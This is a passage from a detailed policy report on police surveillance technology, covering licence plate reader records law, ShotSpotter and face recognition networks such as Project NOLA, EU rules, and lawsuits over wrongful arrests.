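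By December 2027 each agency must also publish a yearly report that includes camera locations, the number of plates read, alerts, resulting stops and arrests, and every government body that received data. The Washington State Attorney General's Office already publishes a register of plate reader systems with links to most agencies' policies. It listed 58 agencies by the end of August 2026, including the police in Everett and Sedro-Woolley. Agencies must register to use the cameras, so both departments apparently plan to use them now that the images are exempt.

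Some records are neither images nor logs, such as an alert email, which may contain a plate number and a location. In MRSC's *Closing the Blinds*, the legal consultant Sarah Doar argues that the agency should remove those details and release the rest. She finds no clear answer for an investigation report in which an officer describes what the camera recorded.

Lawyers also disagree about requests made before the act. Doar believes the exemption covers them. In 2019 the Washington Supreme Court held that filing a request does not create a vested right to the records, so the legislature can block a pending request. Whether a new law applies depends on which event it regulates. Since this act bars disclosure, Doar reasons, it applies to any disclosure after March 30, regardless of when the request arrived.

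A Skagit County judge reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley still had to fulfill the earlier request, according to *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*, the campaign site Stop Flock's summary of a local news report. Higher-court precedent supports Doar's argument, but the judge's ruling binds the two cities unless a higher court reverses it. If the images are gone, as Rodriguez says, the ruling may affect what the cities owe him more than what he gets to see.

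### Freeman v. Redfearn

No such exemption applies in the Colorado case that William Freeman brought against Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, and the records supervisor, Dawn VanAckeren. Freeman had asked for a month of raw images of his own car, with dates, times and places but no analysis. He accepted that the police might withhold images tied to an active case.

VanAckeren answered that department policy and the Flock contract barred the search, and that the city did not possess the pictures. Roberts reports in *Are Flock camera images of your own vehicle available* that the city's lawyer later said the contract did not make Boulder the owner of Flock's data "as against the rest of the world". The lawyer also argued that finding the pictures and removing any linked to a case would create a new record.

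On November 18, 2026, Judge Michael Kotlarczyk refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote that Freeman's request "sought to search a database, not create one" (quoted in Roberts, 2026, *Judge*). In the 1999 case the city relied on, an agency would have had to build a new database with confidential details removed. Fetching existing files from a database is more like pulling papers from several folders. The judge added that if the city were right, police would hardly ever have to release an electronic record.

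He also rejected the contract argument. A government cannot use a contract to escape a statutory duty, and the state's criminal records law does not list a vendor's restrictions among the reasons police may deny a request.

These are strong answers to two common refusals, but the judge has not ordered Boulder to release any images. He decided only that Freeman has a valid claim if his allegations are true. The city may still offer other reasons for withholding the images. Colorado's Supreme Court requires records officers to weigh privacy against the public interest, and Freeman alleges that VanAckeren never did so. Even if Freeman wins, he may get no images, because the ones he requested in December 2025 were gone months before he sued unless someone saved them.

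Freeman and a second plaintiff, Gwen Steel, also claim that the cameras violate the Colorado Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Steel passes the cameras on her way to protests and to gatherings at an Islamic center. The judge found it plausible that the system invades a reasonable expectation of privacy by letting police track people's movements almost perfectly, but he expressly left open whether it does. His ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove their claim. Their lawyer, Andy McNulty, was therefore wrong when he said afterward that a court had "held that Flock's dragnet violates the Colorado Constitution".

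### Sensor locations and trade secrets

Gunshot detection records raise harder problems than license plate images. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. ShotSpotter's classifier code fits this definition well. The sensor locations are less obviously a trade secret, since a competitor would gain little from knowing them. SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's vendor, has better reasons to hide them, because vandals could find the sensors and police could ask for audio from the one nearest a conversation.

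A request for the exact locations may fail before secrecy becomes an issue, because a city like New York doesn't have the list. A resident could argue that the vendor chose the locations to serve the city, but the city doesn't use the list either. By contrast, police can search Flock's images whenever they like.

Residents can check much of the system without the source code. They can request a map of the covered area, the number of sensors per square mile, and every alert with its time, approximate location and outcome. They can also ask for test reports, counts of false and missed alerts, dates of software updates and the instructions given to the company's reviewers. SoundThinking would have trouble defending the secrecy of the counts behind an accuracy rate it advertises.

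If the city won't release a report because part of it is secret, the requester should ask for the rest and for the vendor's written explanation of why that part is secret. Contract terms can also help. For example, a clause in the City of Everett's agreement with Flock lets the city release whatever its own clerk or lawyers decide the law makes public.

### Discovery in criminal cases

A defendant can sometimes get records that a resident can't. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, prosecutors must give the defense certain material, including anything that favors the accused.

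The leading example for face recognition is *State v. Arteaga*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in 2023. Police investigating a robbery sent video to New York's police, whose face recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photos. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for details of the search, but the appeals court reversed. It reasoned that the defense, to challenge the identification, needed information about the technology's reliability, such as the software's error rates and any editing of the photo.

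Courts can also protect a genuine trade secret without hiding it from the defense. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the same New Jersey court gave a defendant access to the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. That year, in *People v. Hardy*, a California appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted ShotSpotter evidence without first holding a hearing on whether the method was scientifically accepted.

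Discovery has serious limits as a way to inform the public. Only someone facing charges can use it, a protective order may stop the defense from sharing what it learns, and a guilty plea usually ends the inquiry. Prosecutors may also be unable to supply records the vendor holds, and the defense then needs a subpoena, which the vendor can fight. Journalists should still search court files for the vendor's name, because motions, expert reports and hearing transcripts are often public. Washington's Driver Privacy Act leaves this route open by allowing disclosure of plate data in court proceedings.

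### The same images can help a stalker

An hour of plate reader images would let a resident see what the cameras capture and whether they read plates correctly, but a month of images of one car could show the driver's violent former partner where the driver lives and works. Ramerman warned the Snohomish County court about stalkers, suspicious spouses and litigants angry with a judge.

InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license-plate cameras that could aid stalkers* describes records requests to Spokane County that show how hard it is to tell good purposes from bad. Jim Leighty, an activist, wanted to know how often a private company's vehicle was carrying immigration detainees to Tacoma, and received a record of one sighting. A private investigator was looking for a parent who had fled another state with their children. The investigator may have been helping a worried family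 or an abuser, and a records clerk can't easily find out which.

The county compared requesters' names with a list of people under protective orders. For anonymous requests, it planned to contact the vehicle's owner, who could go to court to block the release. These checks are sensible, but they would miss an abuser who asked a friend to file the request and whose victim never sought an order.

InvestigateWest notes that the most prominent cases of stalking with Flock cameras have involved police officers, not people making records requests. That doesn't prove public access would be safe, because officers have been able to search for years, while few members of the public knew they could ask for the images.

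| Remedy | What residents could still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish totals only | How many cars the cameras photograph, and how many alerts and stops follow | Totals can't show whether an alert was correct |
| Give drivers their own records | What the system has recorded about them, including errors | People who share a car could track each other |
| Redact images | What the cameras capture and where they point | Dents and stickers can still identify a car |
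| Keep images for less time | The most recent images | A few days can reveal a routine, and proof of errors disappears |

Totals alone may not explain what a system is doing. Denver's public dashboard showed more than 2 million vehicles photographed in a month in 2025 and 175,916 matches with police watchlists, according to The Denver Gazette. That is roughly one match for every 11 vehicles. The watchlists may have been out of date, the cameras may have misread plates, or wanted cars may have passed many times. Someone would have to examine individual matches to find out.

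At ten seconds per picture, a clerk would need about 2,800 hours to redact a million pictures, which is more than a year of full-time work. Software could hide the license plates faster, but nobody could use the redacted pictures to check whether the cameras had read the plates correctly.

Shorter retention limits how far back anyone, including the police, can look, but it does less to hide a routine. Freeman passes five cameras on his way to work. If he also passes five on the way home, the cameras take 50 pictures of him in a five-day week, enough to reveal his commute. Washington's bill originally proposed keeping most images for three days, which a sheriff said could make the cameras useless. The final law allows 21 days.

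The best arrangement would give different people different records. Everyone should get the totals and the access logs, with license plates replaced by codes. Drivers should get images of their own cars after proving their identity. Before releasing the images, the city should notify any co-owner, and it should refuse if the release could endanger someone. An independent auditor should see a random sample of unredacted images and publish the error rate.

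Washington's law provides most of what belongs in the first group but gives drivers no right to their own images, which is stricter than the danger requires. Some open-government advocates reasonably fear that closing the images will hide abuses, but immigration searches across the country came to light through the logs, which stay open. The auditor also needs the images because officers can enter vague reasons in the logs.

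Any such arrangement also needs a rule that a request for records stops their deletion. Boulder took a week to answer Freeman. Under the seven-day retention period that Flock is making its default for new customers, the pictures he asked for would have been deleted by the time he got his reply.

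## Face recognition supplied by subscription or by a private network

Police can use face recognition without owning a database, the software or a camera. Some departments pay a vendor to search its collection of faces for a match to a photo. Others get alerts from a private network that scans faces on the street. A city can read and cancel a subscription contract, but a private network may involve no paperwork. The federal government is becoming a supplier too. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Homeland Security plan to give local police an app that immigration agents use.

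### Paying Clearview for searches

Clearview AI, which once gave free trials to individual officers, now sells subscriptions to police departments. The company says its database holds more than 50 billion images. A search returns the closest matches with links to the pages where they appeared, and the officer has to work out who the person is.

Clearview decides which images to collect and how closely a face must match to appear in the results, while the city decides who gets an account, which photos they may upload and what they may do with a result. Clearview's system stores the search history, which a department's administrator can review. Officers must enter a case number and crime type before searching, but they could enter false ones, as they can with license plate readers. The contract should let the city export the full search history and keep it after the subscription ends, and should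 require Clearview to report any change to the software or the match threshold.

In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law. It agreed never to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop giving police officers trial accounts without their employers' knowledge. It also agreed not to sell to police in Illinois until 2027. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gives a 23% stake in Clearview to people whose faces it collected. Neither settlement shuts down the database or restricts how police in other states use a match.

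Police can also leave a match out of the record when they act on it. Agaro (2025) recounts in *Project Dystopia*, a critical essay for the privacy group EPIC, that Randal Reid of Georgia spent nearly a week in jail because of a false match in Louisiana, a state he had never entered. The New York Times reported that the sheriff's office behind the warrant paid Clearview $25,000 a year, and that a detective had attributed the identification to a "credible source". A city should therefore require officers to name the software in every warrant application and in the file given to the defense.

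### Project NOLA's cameras and watchlist

A nonprofit, Project NOLA, runs the live face recognition network in New Orleans, the first American city known to have one. Bryan Lagarde, a former city police officer, founded the nonprofit in 2009. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them, mainly in and around the French Quarter, can run face recognition, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Camera hosts and donors fund it, and the city pays nothing. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) traces the first face recognition cameras to an $87,000 bequest and dates them to early 2023, though Lagarde has also given the year as 2022.

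Project NOLA's cameras can detect people from about 700 feet away. When one matched a passerby with the watchlist, the software sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The officers looked the person up, went there and tried to make an arrest. Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) that individual officers had downloaded the app and signed up for alerts, and that Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city. Police could not search for a face themselves or change the watchlist.

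Lagarde controlled the list, and accounts differ on who was on it. In 2023 Project NOLA wrote of a database of more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". In July 2025 Lagarde told the television station WDSU, "We only scan for people who have felony warrants" (Schirm (2025), in *Face Value*). That December, NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported about 250 people on "hot lists", including some whom Lagarde was tracking on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. The larger number may cover every stored face and the smaller one only those that set off alerts. But the statement about warrants seems to conflict with NPR's account, since someone Lagarde merely suspects may have no warrant.

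### What city law allowed

The city council banned police face recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in July 2022, by four votes to two. Under the new ordinance, police could search for suspects in violent crimes and for missing people, but could not use the technology for general surveillance. An officer first had to try other ways of identifying the person and then get a supervisor's approval. The department sent a still image to a state center, where at least two examiners had to agree on a match. The department later reported the search to the council.

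Detectives found this slow. A federal audit counted 19 requests in 2023, of which only one produced a useful match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Project NOLA had claimed a role in at least 34 arrests by May 2025. Nobody can check that number, because the city kept no count and the nonprofit publishes only some of its cases. The Washington Post found that at least four of those arrested faced only nonviolent charges. In most of the cases for which police supplied detailed records, officers had left face recognition out of their reports, and the department's mandatory reports to the council included none of the cases. When the ordinance passed, the ACLU of Louisiana had warned that nothing in it ensured the public would learn of violations (*ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance*).

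Defenders say the officers broke no law, because the ordinance let police use face recognition evidence that a third party volunteered. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a resident who sees a crime from her window and calls the police, much as the dissenting judge in Detroit described ShotSpotter. The comparison fits unsolicited tips, but detectives often went to Lagarde for help. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent him stills of the suspect. Project NOLA found a clearer image and a possible name. After police got a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and the cameras detected him a few days later.

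A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video, not for the man's location. But an officer who installs an app to receive alerts has in effect requested them in advance. The New Orleans Police Department's 2022 policy, *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations*, also required every face recognition request to go through the department's intelligence unit.

### The pause and what followed

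On April 8, 2025, after a police captain had questioned the alerts, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Lagarde to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. The Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February. But Project NOLA's staff still received them and passed locations to police by phone, text and email. State police and federal agencies also kept getting the alerts. In May, after ten men escaped from the city's jail, the cameras detected two of the men within ten minutes of state police sending their details, which led to one arrest.

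New Orleans council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance that would have legalized live face recognition for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police could have built their own system or used an outside group's, but the group would have had to sign a contract and follow the city's rules or be cut off. The proposal also barred use for immigration enforcement, but a new state law had made it a felony for local officials to refuse federal immigration agencies' formal requests for cooperation. Council member JP Morrell planned to vote no because he doubted that the city's ban could withstand that law, according to *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025). After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025.

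The next month Project NOLA ended the police's remote access to all its cameras because the mayor had allowed them to give footage to television producers without the camera owners' consent (Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*). It restored access after Kirkpatrick visited on November 4, but the live face recognition alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

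The searches continued after the alerts were turned off. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer, used records requests to obtain emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects that November. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that he filed a complaint and that the department dismissed it on the ground that requests to Lagarde were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice continued into 2026. That is plausible, but Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

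Project NOLA was still adding cameras in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The same month, residents started a petition, *Stop Illegal Surveillance in New Orleans*, asking the council to ban the network and investigate the police. By then the council had not authorized the live alerts or banned the network.

### Whom Project NOLA answers to

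Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because its hosts can unplug their cameras whenever they lose trust in him. He says he requires a case number for each police request and plans to publish how many requests each agency makes. He also says private ownership protects crime victims because nobody can use a public records law to get the footage. He says he would refuse to run searches on behalf of immigration authorities, but the ACLU of Louisiana replies that those authorities could subpoena his data.

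A host can unplug a camera, but the host isn't the person whose face it scans. A bar owner on Bourbon Street also can't see whether the watchlist is accurate. Passersby can't question Lagarde or turn anything off, and neither could the police department's civilian overseers. When the nonprofit and the city fell out over television footage, the nonprofit imposed consequences on the city, whereas accountability requires that the city be able to impose them on the nonprofit.

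Wollenweber told Stanley that when an arrested person appeared to be a gang member, Project NOLA's staff looked for associates on social media and added their pictures to the list. He also found shared passwords and videos of suspects in publicly accessible online folders. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, says that defendants lose the usual safeguards because a private group has no duty to share information about its matches. Wollenweber wrote in The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* that the police department told him it had no records of using face recognition.

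### How many alerts would be right

Suppose a network scans 100,000 faces in a day, and ten belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of everyone else. It produces nine true alerts and about ten false ones (99,990 ÷ 10,000), so an officer who responds to an alert has slightly less than an even chance of finding a wanted person. If only one wanted person walks past that day, about one alert in 12 is right, even though the software's error rates are the same.

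The length of the watchlist also matters because the software compares each face with every entry. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on tests of the live system that London's police use. At the recommended threshold, the system detected 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It wrongly matched about one passerby in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. The table applies those false-match rates, scaled to other watchlist lengths, to the same 100,000 faces, with ten wanted people and 90% detection.

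| Faces on the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| 30,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The first and last rows roughly match the two published sizes of Project NOLA's list. On these assumptions, its alerts could be almost always right or usually wrong, depending on which list the cameras used. Lagarde told NPR that busy days bring hundreds of hits, but measuring accuracy would also require a count of the errors.

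False alerts also affect some people more than others. A cook in the French Quarter who looks like a wanted man will pass the same cameras every day and may set off an alert each time.

### What accuracy tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face recognition software. The best programs find the right person in a collection of millions of police photos more than 99% of the time. Most of those photos show a still face in good light, but street cameras record people from above, in the dark, in hats or looking at their phones. The institute also tests only the software, but a city needs to know how the camera, threshold, watchlist and reviewers perform together.

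The London tests come closer because they took place on real streets. The laboratory found no significant difference in errors by race at the recommended threshold, but Black people got more false matches at lower thresholds. Agaro cites American tests that found more false positives for Asian and African American faces, with the highest rates for African American women.

None of this establishes how accurate Project NOLA is. Lagarde describes his software as a "mashup of multiple algorithms" and won't name the equipment's maker. When WDSU's reporter walked the French Quarter with him for 90 minutes, the system, which had his face on its list, flagged him 74 times. That shows it can repeatedly recognize a volunteer, but not how often it missed him or how many strangers it would mistake for someone else. To measure those, a city would need volunteers both on and off the list, and a record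 of every time one of them passed a camera.

### Which American rules reach a private network

Some duties apply no matter where a face match comes from. Under New Orleans police policy, a face match alone does not justify an arrest, and prosecutors' discovery duties still apply. But if officers keep no record of an alert, the prosecutor may not know there is anything to disclose. ACLU (2025) complained that New Orleans police kept no records of the alerts they received. A city can fix this by requiring officers to save every alert, including the wrong ones.

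The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, normally restrains only the government. A private search can count as the government's if the private party acts as its agent, which depends on how much the police were involved. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. Biometric Update's *The surveillance networks cities do not have to buy* notes that the ruling does not cover street cameras, but that it weakens the argument that information loses constitutional protection because a company collected it.

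State biometric privacy laws can regulate the operator directly. Illinois requires a private organization to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue over violations. A network could hardly get consent from everyone on a street. But the Illinois law exempts government contractors, so a city might free a network from it by signing a contract. Louisiana had no comparable law when Project NOLA began scanning faces.

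Cities can also regulate business cameras. Portland, Oregon, bans private face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. New York City instead requires businesses that collect customers' biometric data to post a sign, and forbids them to sell the data. A sign at a bar's door would do little for someone walking past, so a rule meant for street networks should cover cameras that face the sidewalk.

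Federal spending rules offer a narrower form of control. The Post found that several Project NOLA cameras looked nearly identical to ones made by Dahua, a Chinese company, and that officers had installed a Dahua app. Agencies may not spend federal funds on Dahua's products. This rule could stop a purchase of Dahua equipment, but not a network that used another brand.

### Orchestra and San Francisco's Chapter 19B

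Orchestra, a San Francisco startup, is building a network that would fall outside many face recognition laws. The company had installed more than 100 cameras by July 2026 and planned 900 more within six months, according to eWeek's *Orchestra’s Searchable AI Camera Network Expands in San Francisco Without Clear Oversight* (2026). Businesses host them for free, and Orchestra sells searchable data about what the cameras record. One product follows the city's public dispatch data and assembles footage of nearby emergencies into an evidence file.

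The company says it blurs faces and does not use face recognition. It can still link sightings of the same person by clothing and shoes, which could be enough to follow someone across a neighborhood for an afternoon. It wasn't working with San Francisco's police in July but said it was taking steps to sell to them.

San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, Chapter 19B of its administrative code, governs city departments, not private cameras. A department generally needs an approved policy before it buys surveillance technology or agrees to receive surveillance data regularly from a private party. A contract with Orchestra would therefore raise questions under Chapter 19B, while an occasional request for footage might not. The ordinance also generally lets departments use information that outsiders collect, unless face recognition limits or an approved policy restrict this. Since a 2024 amendment,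 police can start using a technology as long as they submit a policy within a year.

San Francisco's law would be stricter with a network modeled on Project NOLA than with Orchestra. By the time the city reviewed a deal, officers might have been using a network of 1,000 cameras for months. A council could require approval before the first regular use, and define the technology by whether it can follow a person rather than whether it can recognize faces. New Orleans police have drafted a policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, that also covers tracking by clothing and other visible traits.

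### European limits and King's Cross

The result in both cases would be different under the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, a member state must first pass a law permitting such use. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply for it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and no one may use a match alone as the basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

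The EU AI Act's ban also covers work done on behalf of the police, so a department could not avoid it by asking a nonprofit to do the scanning. The New Orleans phone theft would not qualify for an exception, because ordinary theft isn't on the list of crimes that do. The ban would not cover a network acting entirely for itself, but EU data protection law generally forbids identifying people by their faces without explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. The AI Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own.

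London had a small version of Project NOLA before that act existed. In 2019 the Financial Times revealed that the developer of King's Cross, a privately owned district with streets and squares open to the public, had used face recognition. Two cameras had run from 2016 to 2018. The police first denied sharing any pictures with the developer, then admitted supplying images of seven people. Journalists uncovered the system, as in New Orleans, but Britain's data protection regulator had authority over the developer itself and opened an investigation without needing a city contract. The developer dropped its plans to bring the technology back.

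### A city's four choices

An American city without such a regulator can forbid its police from receiving a private network's matches. The ban should cover alerts by app, phone, text or email, whether or not an officer asked for them, and searches that another agency runs as a favor. Officers in Austin and San Francisco got around earlier bans by asking neighboring departments for help. Under a ban, police might miss a dangerous fugitive whom the cameras have seen. The city can reduce that risk with an exception for immediate threats to life, provided that officers report each use within a day or so. It can't stop state and federal agencies from receiving alerts, but it can refuse to allow the network's cameras on city property. In New Orleans, Project NOLA has installed some cameras on city property with the police department's permission.

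A contract on public terms would let police keep the service. The New Orleans draft policy includes some useful terms: a written agreement with any outside group, a lieutenant's approval, and a log of every use. The city should also decide who goes on the watchlist, set the match threshold, and publish the results of an independent street test before the first alert. Lagarde might not accept these conditions, since he doesn't want police to run their own searches. If a network refuses, the city should stop using it.

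Kirkpatrick would prefer the city to run its own system. Voters could then hold someone responsible, and public records law would apply. But a city that has trouble maintaining ordinary cameras, as New Orleans does, may struggle with this one. Its records would also be easier for other governments to demand. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect people if state or federal authorities stepped in to use the system. Federal money can come with similar demands. In August 2026 New Orleans decided not to apply for a policing technology grant that required help with deportations, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

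Leaving the network alone is the worst of the four options, though it costs nothing and avoids a difficult vote. Officers can keep using the matches informally, and the council has no error rate to examine or contract to cancel. A ban with an emergency exception is a better starting point, because a council can adopt it without building or buying anything and can still negotiate a contract later if the network passes a public test.

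## Seeking redress when someone is harmed

Even a city with careful rules will sometimes arrest or injure the wrong person. That person may have a claim against the officer, the city, the vendor or the owner of the property where the equipment stands, but each has different defenses.

| Defendant | Usual claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Violation of constitutional rights | Qualified immunity |
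| City | Violation of constitutional rights | The violation must come from the city's own policy or custom |
| City | Negligence under state law | Immunity statutes and short deadlines |
| Vendor | Violation of constitutional rights | The vendor must count as a state actor |
| Vendor | Negligence or a defective product | Proving that the vendor's error caused the harm |
| Property owner | Negligence | Proving that the owner should have prevented the danger |

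### Claims against officers and cities

Section 1983 is the federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. After a wrong alert or face match, people usually claim that officers arrested them without probable cause. Probable cause means enough trustworthy information for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime.

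A computer's mistake doesn't automatically make a stop or an arrest unlawful. Courts consider what the officers knew and whether they should have verified that information. In 2009 San Francisco police held Denise Green at gunpoint after a license plate reader misread one digit of her plate. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the officer ought to have looked at the plate himself, and the city later paid her $495,000. In 2024 Aurora, Colorado, paid $1.9 million to a family with four girls. Police had ordered them out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a motorcycle stolen in another state.

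An officer who is sued can claim qualified immunity, which blocks damages unless the officer violated a clearly established right. In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York explained that "arguable" probable cause is enough to protect an arresting officer, meaning that competent officers could disagree about whether the evidence sufficed. Qualified immunity favors police who use new technology, because few earlier rulings will have established what they have to check. But a judge can't grant immunity before trial if it depends on disputed facts.

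A city can't claim qualified immunity, but *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, limits its liability under Section 1983. A city isn't liable merely because it employs the officer. The violation must result from the city's own policy or custom, such as a council decision, an order from the police chief or a practice so widespread that it works like a rule. Poor training counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk.

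If a police chief ordered officers to search everyone near a gunshot alert, the city would probably be liable for the searches, but it probably wouldn't be if one officer did so in violation of a written rule. A city can therefore protect itself with a good policy that it barely enforces, unless the plaintiff can prove a pattern of ignored violations.

In practice, cities usually pay on their officers' behalf. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied police misconduct cases in dozens of jurisdictions for *Police Indemnification* (2014) and found that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered.

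People can bring claims such as negligence under state law, but states limit suits against their cities. In Illinois, police who are enforcing the law are generally liable only for "willful and wanton" conduct, which is much worse than carelessness. Many states also require early notice of a claim, within 90 days in New York and within six months for injuries in California. These deadlines don't apply to Section 1983 claims, but they can bar a negligence claim before the injured person learns that an alert or a match played a part.

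### Michael Williams in Chicago

On the night of May 31, 2020, during the unrest after the police murder of George Floyd, Michael Williams was giving his 25-year-old neighbor, Safarian Herring, a ride when a bullet hit and killed Herring. Williams, then 65, told police that someone outside had fired through an open window. Police relied on a ShotSpotter alert to conclude that Williams had fired the shot inside the car, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. Prosecutors charged him with murder, and he spent nearly a year in jail.

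Chicago's contract with the vendor contained a warning that police usually could not rely on the system to detect shots inside vehicles or buildings. In July 2021 a judge dismissed the charges at the request of prosecutors, who said they did not have enough evidence.

Williams sued the city in July 2022 and asked the court to ban its use of ShotSpotter. He did not sue SoundThinking. In early 2026 Chicago agreed to pay him $500,000 through an offer of judgment, a procedure in which a defendant offers to let the court enter judgment against it for a stated sum. A plaintiff who refuses such an offer and later wins less has to pay the defendant's costs from after the offer was made. The city's spokesperson stressed that the judgment included no finding that Williams's claims were valid or the city responsible.

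The procedure also kept the case away from the city council, which must approve settlements of more than $100,000 but doesn't vote on an offer of judgment. Williams got compensation, but council members lost a chance to ask in public why detectives had built a case on evidence described as unreliable in the city's own contract. A separate $90,000 payment, to two men who said police had improperly stopped them because of ShotSpotter alerts, was too small to need the council's approval.

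SoundThinking (2026) disputes the usual account of its role in the Williams case. Police arrested Williams on August 28, 2020, nearly three months after the alert, and the company points out that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. It adds that police and prosecutors decide whom to arrest and charge. When the company learned that prosecutors thought the shot had come from inside the car, it told them that the system is not designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle and that the recordings did not support their theory. It believes that this led to Williams's release, and it says his defense lawyers had the same recordings but failed to raise the point.

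The company deserves credit if it corrected the prosecutors without being asked. But its account suggests that the ShotSpotter evidence mattered a great deal, since prosecutors probably wouldn't have dropped a murder case over evidence they weren't using. The statement gives no date for the company's call, so it doesn't show how long Williams stayed in jail before anyone pointed out the problem. Emphasizing the prosecutors' responsibility also leaves Williams with one fewer party to sue, because prosecutors have absolute immunity for their charging decisions.

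Williams would have had trouble suing the vendor, SoundThinking, because it could have answered that it had warned the city of the limitation in a written clause and that police had ignored the warning. The clause also weakened Chicago's position, because the city could not easily claim that it had not been told.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a downtown store. Face recognition software had matched grainy video of the thief with an old driver's license photo of Williams. Prosecutors dropped the case, and police later called their own investigation "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*.

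Williams first asked for an apology and a change of policy. When that failed, he sued with the help of the ACLU of Michigan, and he settled in June 2024 after more than three years. He reportedly received $300,000, less than Michael Williams would later get from Chicago, but his settlement also changed how Detroit investigates crimes:

- Police have to follow new limits on when and how they use face recognition.
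- They have to change how they run photo lineups after a match. The software tends to find someone who resembles the culprit, so a witness will often pick that person. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, called the result "a rigged lineup".
- Officers must have training in the technology's risks.
- Police and prosecutors must tell the defense when they have used face recognition.
- A federal court can enforce these terms for four years.

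Williams did not get the ban he wanted. The settlement also came too late for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in 2023 after a face recognition match. She was heavily pregnant, and the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. Michigan Public counted at least three wrongful arrests of this kind in the city. Police said that after Williams's arrest they had adopted a policy requiring three independent approvals. If that policy was in force when they arrested Woodruff, the written rule wasn't enough, which is why the court's power to enforce the settlement is valuable.

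Like Michael Williams, he sued the city and not the company behind the software.

### When a vendor counts as a state actor

The Constitution generally restrains governments, so someone suing a company under Section 1983 must prove that the company is a state actor. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), the Supreme Court set out two requirements. The harm must come from the use of a state-created right or rule, or from someone the state is responsible for, and it must be fair to describe the private party as a state actor. The creditor in that case met both by using a Virginia procedure under which the sheriff seized a debtor's property. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under a contract was a state actor, because the state owed them medical care and had delegated that duty to him.

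Government money or permission alone doesn't make a private operator a state actor. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the nonprofit running New York's public access television channels was not a state actor, because governments have not traditionally been the only ones to run such channels.

A company that only sells cameras to police would probably fail these tests. A gunshot detection vendor has closer ties to the police, because its reviewers decide which sounds to report to officers. Project NOLA may come closest to passing in some cases. When a detective sent pictures of a suspect to the nonprofit and it put the man on its watchlist, the two were arguably acting together, much like the creditor and the sheriff.

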